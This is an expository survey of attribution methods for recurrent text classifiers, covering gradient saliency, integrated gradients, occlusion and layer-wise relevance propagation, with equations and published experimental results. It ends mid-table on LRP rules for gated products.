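# Comparing gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on recurrent text models

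## Recurrent text classifiers and what a word's score should mean

A neural network classifies the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. Which words led to that classification?

An attribution method gives each word a relevance score for how much it contributed to the network's output. Three families of these methods have long been used on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Gradient saliency uses derivatives of the output, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the output back through the layers, and occlusion blanks out a word and records how the output changes. Most studies comparing them date from 2017 to 2022. The methods often disagree about the same sentence in the same network, and judging between them requires some knowledge of what the network computes and a decision about what a score should measure.

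### How the network reaches its answer

A network works on numbers, so a lookup table first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. The embedding of the $t$-th word in a text of $T$ words is $x_t$. A recurrent network processes these vectors in order and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that summarises the words so far. The simplest kind overwrites this state at every step and tends to lose information about early words.

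The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell $c_t$ and a set of gates that control it. In the common form that Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write out, each step computes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
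f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) && \text{candidate signal}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are weights that the network learns in training, and $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

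Suppose the network has just reached "hate". It uses the new word and the previous hidden state to compute a candidate signal $g_t$, which might go into memory. The input gate sets how much of $g_t$ enters, and the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays. The sum of the two is the new cell state. The output gate then sets how much of the squashed cell state passes into the hidden state, which the network uses at the next step.

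After the last word, a linear layer turns the final hidden state into one number per class, the class score or logit:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h_T + b_c$$

The softmax function converts class scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

It matters whether a method explains a class's score or its probability. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. A word that lowers the second class's score to 0 raises that probability to 0.88 without changing the first class's score. A probability therefore mixes evidence for a class with evidence against the other classes, as Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) point out in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. However, when a method explains scores, a word that raises every class score by the same amount gets credit for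 each class even though it changes no probability.

Many text classifiers are bidirectional. A second LSTM, with its own weights, reads the sentence backwards, and the output layer receives the final hidden states of both LSTMs. Each word therefore reaches the output by two routes. For the first word, the route through the forward LSTM is long and the route through the backward LSTM is short.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a slimmer relative. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe it as a blend of the old state and a candidate:

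$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory cell and no output gate. A single update gate $z_t$ sets both how much old content stays and how much new content enters, while a reset gate limits how much of the old state the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ can draw on. Since the candidate is a tanh output, the new state, which blends the old state with the candidate, stays between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's cell can grow well beyond that range.

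### Where credit gets hard to assign

An LSTM multiplies gates by signals, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual words. If an input gate has the value 0.9 and the candidate signal is −0.8, the cell gains −0.72. Arithmetic can't divide that amount between the gate and the signal, because setting either to zero removes all of it. Both factors also depend on the words. In "not good", the word "not" could act by changing a gate that the signal from "good" must pass through. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, take the view that gates control the flow of information and are not themselves information, which would give the signal all the credit. That is a reasonable reading of how the LSTM's inventors meant it to work, but it is still an assumption about what a trained network does.

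Then there is the memory, which adds things up over time. Substituting the cell equation into itself gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

so the final cell is a sum with one term per word, each shrunk by all the forget gates that come after it. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 for twenty steps leaves 12% of the original amount; one that stays at 0.99 leaves 82%. It is tempting to read the terms off as the words' contributions and stop there. But $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on $h_{t-1}$, hence on every earlier word, and the forget gates depend on later ones. Poerner and colleagues tested a method that splits the cell's contents by time step in roughly this way. It did well on LSTMs, yet they advise against it, since it misses information that travels by any other route than the additive one.

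The squashing functions saturate, meaning that they go flat for large inputs. A word that raises a cell entry from 0 to 1 increases the entry's tanh by 0.76, while a word that raises it from 3 to 4 increases the tanh by only 0.004. This could mean that the second word contributed less evidence, or that it contributed the same evidence to an entry that was already large. The three families of methods handle this differently, which explains much of their disagreement.

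### The sentiment model that several comparisons share

Much of the evidence on LSTMs comes from one small bidirectional network with 60-dimensional embeddings and a hidden layer of size 60. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 movie-review sentences. People labeled the sentences and the phrases and single words inside them, 215,154 pieces in all, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues released the trained network, so later groups could run their methods on the same weights.

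*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the released model sorted 46.3% of the 2,210 test sentences correctly into five classes. With neutral sentences left out, it classified 82.9% correctly as positive or negative. Li and colleagues had reported somewhat higher accuracies for their bidirectional LSTM, 48.8% and 87.8%.

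The network is wrong more often than right on the five-class task, which affects how one should read its word scores. For example, it misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us". When Arras and colleagues examined the error in 2019, the LRP scores suggested that the network had ignored "never", perhaps because "fails" carried such strong sentiment. These scores may accurately describe how the network classified the sentence, even though a person would consider them a bad account of what the sentence means.

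### From a class score to a score for each word

An attribution method takes a trained network, an input text and a target class (the class whose score the method explains), and returns a relevance score $R_t$ for each word. A positive relevance score marks a word as evidence for the target class, even when that class is "very negative". In the sentence about the hated movie, one would expect "hate" to get a positive score for the target "very negative" and "interesting" to get a negative one.

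The target can be the class the network predicted or the class a human annotator assigned. These differ only when the network is wrong. Scores for the predicted class then show which words led to the error, while scores for the true class show which words kept the network from the correct answer. In the 2017 study by Arras and colleagues, the network classified a very negative review containing the phrase "must-see list" as very positive. With the true class as the target, LRP gave "must-see" a negative score, meaning that the word counted against the correct answer. In a later study, Arras and colleagues recommend using the predicted class to understand individual predictions, though they use the true class in that study's deletion experiment.

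Some methods give signed scores, which distinguish words that support the target class from words that oppose it. Others give unsigned scores, such as the length of a derivative, which show that a word matters but not in which direction. A low unsigned score usually belongs to a word the network barely responds to, like "of" or "the", whereas a low signed score can belong to the strongest counter-evidence in the sentence. An experiment that deletes the lowest-scoring words first will therefore remove very different words depending on the kind of score.

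There is also some bookkeeping. The network receives 60 numbers per word, so gradient methods and LRP produce 60 relevance values where the reader wants one. The usual remedy is to add them up:

$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{60} R_{t,d}$$

If a word's score is the sum of signed values across its embedding dimensions, a word with +5 on one dimension and −5 on another scores zero, just like a word the network ignored. Summing squared or absolute values prevents this cancellation but loses the sign. Li and colleagues avoided the choice by drawing a heat map with a separate cell for every dimension of every word, which keeps all the detail but doesn't rank the words. Occlusion can score a word without combining values across dimensions, because it can blank the whole embedding at once.

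### Faithful scores and plausible ones

Word scores can be judged by their plausibility or their faithfulness. Earlier work had often conflated these two standards, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

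The words a network relies on can differ from the words a person considers important. In the 20 newsgroups corpus, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts to the electronics group. Poerner and colleagues reason that a network trained on the corpus has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. LRP, applied to a convolutional network, marked the name as relevant in one post, but the human annotator who listed the important words in that post did not include it. Scoring LRP against the annotator's list would penalize it for a result that is probably true of the network, although the frequency count and the LRP score do not prove that the network relied on the name.

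Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process. If they understood the process, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

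Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two must differ on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Another weakness of a list of word scores is that it suggests words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind tests that erase words, but they do not endorse it. An LSTM's gates are designed to let earlier words affect how later ones are processed, so what "good" contributes depends on whether "not" came first.

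Researchers still use both the distinction and the graded view. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

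A more concrete definition appeared in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions (changes one could make to the input, say) and a tolerance $\xi$. It has two conditions. The first is agreement: the relevance scores must predict what the interventions do. If $\Delta s$ is the change in the class score that one observes and $\hat{\Delta} s$ is the change the relevance scores imply, then

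$$|\Delta s - \hat{\Delta} s| \le \xi$$

Suppose the class score for "very negative" is 4 and "hate" has a relevance score of 3. Removing "hate" should then lower the class score to about 1. If the class score only falls to 3.5, the relevance score was off by 2.5. The second condition, validity, is that the interventions must be of a kind the model learned to handle in training. Otherwise the observed change may only show how the model behaves on input unlike its training data.

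By this standard, Madsen and colleagues find fault with two of the three families. Gradients can fail agreement because they measure the response to an infinitely small change, while people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Occlusion does remove the word, but it can fail validity because it commonly substitutes a vector of zeros or a random token. The team works at Guide Labs, which trains its own language models with masked-out words so that a missing word is a familiar input. Their argument favours that design, but the two conditions are useful without it.

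It is hard to tell whether a sentence with a word blanked or deleted is a valid input for the released sentiment LSTM. Its training used dropout, which randomly switches off units, at a rate of 0.1, so individual numbers in a word's vector were sometimes missing, but almost never all 60. The training data included phrases as well as full sentences, so a shortened sentence may sometimes resemble it, though deleting a word from the middle seldom leaves a natural phrase. If the class score drops when "hate" is replaced with zeros, the word may have driven the classification or the row of zeros in mid-sentence may have disrupted the network, and the size of the drop does not show which.

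## Gradient-based saliency

Gradient methods compute how fast the class score would change if a word's embedding moved a tiny distance. Because they leave the text unchanged, they avoid the question of whether a text with a word blanked out is a valid input. Standard software computes derivatives like these whenever it trains a network, so the methods need little computation and are easy to apply to any architecture.

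### From one class score to one gradient per word

The program first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores every gate, signal and state. The user then picks a target class $c$. Because the class score is $w_c \cdot h_T + b_c$, its derivative with respect to the final hidden state is the weight vector $w_c$. Backpropagation through time carries this derivative back to the words. It treats the recurrent network as a deep network with one layer per word and applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first.

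In an LSTM two vectors make the trip: $\delta^h_t$, the derivative of the class score with respect to the hidden state, and $\delta^c_t$, its derivative with respect to the cell state. At each step the program computes

$$\delta^c_t = f_{t+1} \odot \delta^c_{t+1} + \delta^h_t \odot o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t))$$

where the first term is zero at the last word. It then finds the derivative at the candidate signal and at each gate:

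$$
\begin{aligned}
a^g_t &= \delta^c_t \odot i_t \odot (1 - g_t^2) & a^i_t &= \delta^c_t \odot g_t \odot i_t \odot (1 - i_t)\\
a^f_t &= \delta^c_t \odot c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1 - f_t) & a^o_t &= \delta^h_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1 - o_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The transposed weight matrices turn these four vectors into the gradient for the word, $G_t$, and into the hidden-state derivative for the step before:

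$$G_t = \sum_{k \in \{g,i,f,o\}} U_k^\top a^k_t \qquad\qquad \delta^h_{t-1} = \sum_{k \in \{g,i,f,o\}} W_k^\top a^k_t$$

Every term in the gradient is a product in which each step back through a gate or a tanh multiplies the derivative by that unit's slope, and each direct step from one cell state to the previous one multiplies it by the forget gate's value. Most problems with gradients in LSTMs come from these factors.

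A bidirectional network produces one such vector from each of its two LSTMs, and the two vectors are summed. Arras and colleagues note that one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute the saliency of every word in a text.

### Four ways to get a single number

Researchers have reduced the gradient vector to one score in several ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{L1 norm:} \quad & R_t = \sum_d |G_{t,d}| & \qquad \text{L2 norm:} \quad & R_t = \sqrt{\sum_d G_{t,d}^2}\\
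\text{mean:} \quad & R_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d G_{t,d} & \qquad \text{gradient×input:} \quad & R_t = \sum_d G_{t,d}\, x_{t,d}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D$ is the number of embedding dimensions. Arras and colleagues square the L2 norm, which leaves the word ranking unchanged but exaggerates contrasts in a heat map, because a gradient twice as long gets four times the score.

Taking the mean of a token's gradient entries can give a score of zero even when the token affects the output. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several small LSTMs by hand so that their workings were known in advance. One of them decides whether a string has more a's than b's, using a single memory unit that goes up for each "a" and down by the same amount for each "b". The letters enter as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gradient at every position has the form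 $(k, -k)$, whichever letter is there. The mean of these entries is zero for every letter, although the network solves the task perfectly. The norm gives all letters the same positive score. Gradient×input picks out the entry that belongs to the letter, so each "a" gets $+k$ and each "b" gets $-k$, which matches their opposite effects on the memory unit.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, take more work. One chooses a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for "no information", often all-zero embeddings, and moves from it to the real text in $m$ equal steps along a straight line. At each point one computes the gradient. The score is the average gradient times the distance the word's embedding has travelled:

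$$R_t = (x_t - \bar{x}_t) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} G_t\Big(\bar{x} + \frac{k}{m}(x - \bar{x})\Big)$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, with enough steps the word scores sum to $s_c(x) - s_c(\bar{x})$, the difference between the class scores of the text and the baseline. Users can check the arithmetic by comparing the sum with this difference. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Poerner and colleagues used 50 steps. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tried 100 and 1,000 steps on LSTM classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, and the results differed by at most 3%.

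All of these methods can start from the class probability instead of the class score. In a two-class network with a single output $s$ and probability $P = \sigma(s)$, the gradient of the probability is $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of the score. This factor is the same for every word, so the word ranking stays the same. The ranking can change for integrated gradients, because the factor varies along the path. This fits what Bastings and colleagues observed in their two-class tasks, where the choice made a real difference only for integrated gradients. With more classes, the gradient of the probability also depends on the gradients of the other scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain.

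### What a derivative assumes

A gradient describes the network's response near the input it has just read. For a small change $\delta$ in one embedding,

$$s_c(x_t + \delta) \approx s_c(x_t) + G_t \cdot \delta$$

with the other words held fixed. The L2 norm of $G_t$ is the fastest rate at which the score can rise when the embedding moves in the most favourable direction. It says how much a change at this word could matter, which is a different thing from how much the word has contributed. Gradient×input comes closer to a contribution. If one puts $\delta = -x_t$ into the formula, the predicted drop in the class score is $G_t \cdot x_t$. Gradient×input is therefore a straight-line forecast of what occlusion with zeros would measure.

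The forecast is exact when the class score is linear in the word's embedding. An LSTM is far from linear, and $-x_t$ is not a small change, so the forecast can be badly wrong. Even a small change to the embedding of "hate" usually gives a vector that matches no word, and there is little reason to expect the network to behave sensibly on such inputs.

### Evidence for and evidence against

In 2017 Arras and colleagues compared the squared gradient norm with LRP on the released sentiment LSTM. They coloured the words of 21 test sentences by score, using the true class as the target. The gradient norm gave comparatively high scores to "thrilling" in the very negative sentence "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be", to "must-see" in another very negative review, and to "difficult" in a very positive one ("a worthy entry into a very difficult genre"). The colouring did not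 show that these words counted against the target class. LRP scores are signed, and LRP gave "thrilling" a negative score for the target "very negative". It also distinguished "worthy" from "difficult" in the very positive sentence.

The methods differed more subtly on negation. For the target class "very negative", LRP scored "n't" and "not" as evidence against the class when a word like "waste" or "horrible" followed, and as evidence for it when a word like "funny" or "good" followed. Gradient saliency based on a norm cannot show this change of sign, because a norm is never negative.

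The same team then scored every word in all 2,210 test sentences for the class "very positive" and listed the extremes.

| Method | Ten highest scores | Ten lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's |
| LRP | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |

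Gradient saliency ranks words with a strong meaning of any kind, such as "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", highest and function words lowest, as expected of an unsigned score.

The LRP list looks much better, but this shows only that it is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what English speakers think of these words. It still has "wall" and "screen" among its ten strongest signs of a rave review. The comparison was also uneven, because it set an unsigned score against a signed one. Gradient×input is signed too, but Arras and colleagues added it to their comparison only in 2019. The 2017 heat maps are therefore stronger evidence against squaring the gradient than against using derivatives. An unsigned score may be enough for someone who only wants to know which words the network is sensitive to, in either direction.

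### Saturated units

Gradient×input keeps the sign, but it is as vulnerable as the gradient norm to flat regions of the activation functions. The slope of a sigmoid gate is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the gate is half open and about 0.01 when it is at 0.99. So a word that fully opens a gate gets almost no credit for it. The same happens with a saturated tanh. This matters in LSTMs because gates work most cleanly when they are fully open or fully shut.

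In an extreme case, Hao built a network that reads a string of brackets and predicts the closing bracket that has to come next. It does this without error by keeping a stack of unclosed brackets in its cell. To copy the right bracket to the top of the stack, it pushes a tanh far into its flat region, where the gradient is almost zero. Gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients all gave every bracket a score of zero, even though the network depends entirely on those brackets.

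Integrated gradients fail here even though they were designed to overcome saturation. A unit that is flat at the real input was usually steep somewhere on the path from the baseline, so averaging the gradient along that path should capture the steep part. Another of Hao's networks shows that this works only partly. The network detects whether certain letters occur in a certain order, for example an "a" somewhere before a "b", and one constant sets how strongly its units saturate. With the constant at 8, gradient×input gave all zeros, while integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at 64. But the integrated gradients heat maps at 8, 16 and 64 were visibly different, even though the three networks classify identically and the size of their counting step differs by less than 0.001.

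For example, suppose a single unit's output is $\tanh(64\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Nearly all of the rise happens before $\alpha$ reaches 0.03. Fifty evenly spaced steps put only one point in that stretch, so the score comes out at about 0.37 instead of 1. A user can notice this error because the scores don't add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline, and more steps would fix it. But even with more steps, nearly all the credit would come from the first 3% of the path, where every word is at a tiny fraction of its normal strength and the gates may have values they never take on real text.

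The user must also choose a baseline. Any word whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of zero, however much it affects the network's output, and with a baseline of zeros, words with short embedding vectors tend to score lower. Bastings and colleagues tried both zeros and the embedding for unknown words as baselines on LSTMs with planted shortcuts, and each worked better on some datasets.

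### Why early words fade

The recursion for $\delta^c_t$ has one more consequence. Suppose one follows only the route that stays inside the memory cell and ignores every detour through the hidden states. Then the recursion collapses to

$$\delta^c_t \approx \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot o_T \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_T)) \odot w_c$$

The gradient for an early word contains the product of all later forget gates. Each gate is below 1, so the product shrinks with each additional word.

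Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the result vanishing saliency. They reach it by a slightly different road. They write the gradient as a chain of derivatives from each hidden state to the one before, and argue that the terms containing weight matrices die out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. What remains at each step is

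$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

Multiplying the output gate, the tanh slope and the forget gate at every step greatly exaggerates the decay along the route through the cell. On that route, the output gate and tanh slope enter only once, at the end. With an output gate of 0.5, a tanh slope of 0.8 and a forget gate of 0.99, multiplying all three at each of twenty steps leaves a factor of about one in a hundred million, while the cell route leaves 0.33. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual textbook account that a forget gate close to 1 lets the gradient pass through many steps without decaying, which is right for this route.

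In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) split an LSTM's gradient into the part that runs through the cell and the parts that run through the hidden states. The hidden-state parts contain products of weight matrices, so with large weights they can grow at every step and outweigh the cell part. They studied training, but the gradient used for saliency reaches the words through the same chain of states. A trained LSTM may therefore give an early word a faint gradient, or a strong one that reflects little of what the cell has stored.

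### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested the fading on artificial data. Each example has 100 time steps with 100 features per step, all random noise. In a rectangular block of steps and features, the "box", they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Only the box separates the classes, so a good saliency map should light up there and nowhere else. They scored each map $R$ with a weighted Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

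$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The table lists this similarity, followed by the network's test accuracy. The early box covers roughly the first 30 steps, the middle box steps 30 to 70, and the late box the last 30.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
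| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

Ismail and colleagues introduce the problem with the early box, but it is the weakest evidence. The LSTM's accuracy there was 53.4%, which is close to guessing with two classes. It had not learned to use the box, so a map that showed nothing there was correct. The same is true of the bidirectional LSTM on the early and middle boxes.

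The plain LSTM classified 98.6% of the middle-box examples correctly, so it must have carried information from the box across some 30 steps of noise. Yet its map showed importance only in the last few steps, which contained no signal. In a sense the gradient is still right about those steps, because a signal there would have changed the output, but a reader who takes the map as a list of what the network used will be wrong.

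Even here the figure of 0.000 needs careful interpretation. The network could probably classify from a few steps near the end of the box, since the same shift occurs in many features at once, so a faithful map might not fill the whole box. The measure also compares the raw sizes of the gradients and inputs, so a map in exactly the right place would score near zero if its gradients were a thousand times smaller than the inputs. Results from the networks with max pooling suggest that this happened. Their output layer receives the largest value that each hidden unit reaches at any step, which gives the gradient a short route to early steps. They classified almost perfectly and still scored about 0.002 on every box, including the late one, where distance in time can hardly be the reason.

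Later work by part of the same team adds evidence for the time bias. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeated the box test with precision and recall instead of the similarity measure, and both rose as the box moved towards the end. They also tested LSTMs on ten other artificial datasets. The LSTMs scored 99% or 100%, so a failure to learn the task can't explain the poor saliency results. Gradient precision averaged 0.113 below that of a random ranking, and the precision of integrated gradients averaged 0.083 below it.

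Vanishing gradients may not explain all of that. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested occlusion and other gradient-free methods on similar data. On LSTMs, the rankings from these methods were no easier to distinguish from random ones than those from gradient-based methods. Across architectures, the methods often found the right time steps but not the right features within them. The second failure matters less for text, because a reader wants a score for each word rather than for each dimension of its embedding.

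### Changing the network instead of the method

Input-cell attention, the remedy proposed in 2019, changes the LSTM itself. At each step, a small attention module forms several weighted averages of all the inputs so far and passes them to the cell, which would otherwise receive only the current input. This connects the last step directly to every earlier input, so the gradient can reach those inputs without passing through the steps in between. The similarity scores rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 wherever the box was placed. The method doesn't help explain an existing ordinary LSTM, because the new network has to be trained from scratch and may solve the task differently.

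Saliency guided training, the 2021 remedy, changes how the network is trained but not its architecture. At every update, the program overwrites each of the lowest-gradient words with the preceding high-gradient word and penalises the network if its output changes. This removed the time bias on the box data. Ismail and colleagues also tried it on bidirectional LSTMs that classified film reviews averaging 774 tokens. Removing the highest-gradient words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.200 after normal training and 0.240 after guided training, compared with 0.056 for removing random words. Gradients therefore identified words that mattered in long texts even without guided training, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that gradients on LSTMs are no better than noise.

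### Fading and forgetting

An early word's low gradient score is correct when only the forget gates caused it, because they shrink the word's gradient and its content in memory by the same factor. If only 12% of the content survives, the gradient also falls to 12%, so the low score reflects how little of the word the network retains.

Gradient saliency can be misleading when a recurrent model retains information about an early word but the gradient for that word vanishes. Consider a single recurrent unit that updates itself by $m_t = \tanh(3 m_{t-1})$, with a starting value set by the first word. From any nonzero starting value, the unit soon settles near +0.995 or −0.995 and stays there, so it permanently stores the sign of that value. Yet each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, which leaves it almost zero after ten steps. The gradient is this small because a slightly different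 first word would have led to the same final state, but it doesn't show that a word that flipped the sign would have led to the opposite state.

*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes memories with two stable states as perfect stores with vanishing gradients. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) had already linked a vanishing gradient to a state that is about to converge on an attractor, a resting point that all nearby states lead to. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) concludes that keeping information and keeping gradients are related but distinct. An LSTM can use the loop in its hidden state as a two-state memory that holds one bit, for instance to record that it has passed a "not".

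An LSTM can carry information forward even with its forget gates shut. Hao built a second network for the letter-order task that clears its cell at every step and passes information along through the hidden state. For a string such as "acb", the answer depends on the "a", but gradient and gradient×input credited only the final "b". Looking at the forget gates would also have been misleading, because they suggest that the network had lost the "a".

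Forget gates and gradients, even together, therefore cannot show whether an early input affects the output. Testing this requires changing the input and checking whether the output changes. Ismail and colleagues did something close to this with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, in which people performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest periods alone identified the task no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the features that a plain LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features ranked highest for the input-cell attention network lowered it by 6%. The plain LSTM had therefore been using activity that its own gradients ranked too low, unless the removal itself disrupted the network.

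On short texts with a bidirectional network the danger is smaller, because the backward LSTM reads the first word last. In 2017 Arras and colleagues added up the scores by position in the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words. For most classes, the second half of the sentence received the larger share under both the gradient norm and LRP. Decay alone would have favoured both ends equally, and the team attributes the difference to reviewers' tendency to put their verdict last. When sentences were scored for the class "neutral", however, relevance gathered at both ends, where one LSTM or the other takes its final steps.

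## Layer-wise relevance propagation through gates and memory

LRP divides the class score among the words, so the word scores should add up to roughly the class score. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers, whose layers mostly compute weighted sums. An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, and LRP needs a separate rule for these products. Several such rules exist, and the choice of rule changes which words receive credit.

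### Dividing a weighted sum

The program first runs the network forward and stores the value of every unit. It then gives the output unit of the target class a relevance equal to the class score $s_c$, gives the other output units zero, and works backwards. Suppose unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of inputs $a_i$,

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

and has relevance $R_j$. The epsilon rule passes to input $i$ the share

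$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Each input to a unit receives a fraction of the unit's relevance. The numerator is the input's contribution to the unit's sum, and the denominator is that sum plus a small stabilizer $\epsilon$, often 0.001, which prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive relevances of almost exactly 3 and −1. If an input feeds several units, its shares from each are added together.

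An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. This holds even when the tanh is saturated and its derivative is close to zero. When the relevance reaches the embeddings, the program adds up each word's 60 values.

If every layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, the scores at the input sum to the class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists this conservation property as the axiom that defines LRP. In practice it holds only approximately, because some relevance never reaches the words. A bias acts as an extra input with the constant value 1, so it receives a share of the relevance, but it has no layer below it to pass that share to. If the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 4 and the bias contributes 2, half of the relevance stays at the bias.

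The stabilizer $\epsilon$ absorbs very little relevance unless positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.99 sum to 0.01, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 absorbs 9% of the relevance.

When Arras and colleagues extended LRP to LSTMs in 2017, they included an optional setting that makes conservation exact by spreading each bias's share of the relevance evenly over the unit's inputs. However, an input with the value zero then receives as much of that share as any other. They left the setting off by default, and most later work on LSTMs does not redistribute the biases' share.

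Integrated gradients distribute the difference between the class scores of the text and the baseline, while LRP distributes the whole class score of the text. That score includes whatever the network would produce for a text of all-zero embeddings, which is seldom zero in a network with biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore slightly oversimplifies when it says that the two methods preserve the same kind of total and differ only in how they distribute it.

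### Four rules for a product

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it doesn't apply to the product of an input gate and a candidate signal. That product needs a separate rule to determine how much of its relevance $R_p$ goes to the gate and how much to the signal.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, a rule now known as signal-take-all or LRP-all. The same year, Ding and colleagues, who were explaining machine translation, divided the relevance in proportion to the values of the two factors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used the proportional rule in *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tracing a delayed reward back to the actions that led to it, and added a rule that gives each factor half the relevance. In 2019, Arras and colleagues tried a fourth rule, which divides the relevance in proportion to absolute values. The last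 column of the table shows the result of each rule for a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.8 and a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, 1 |
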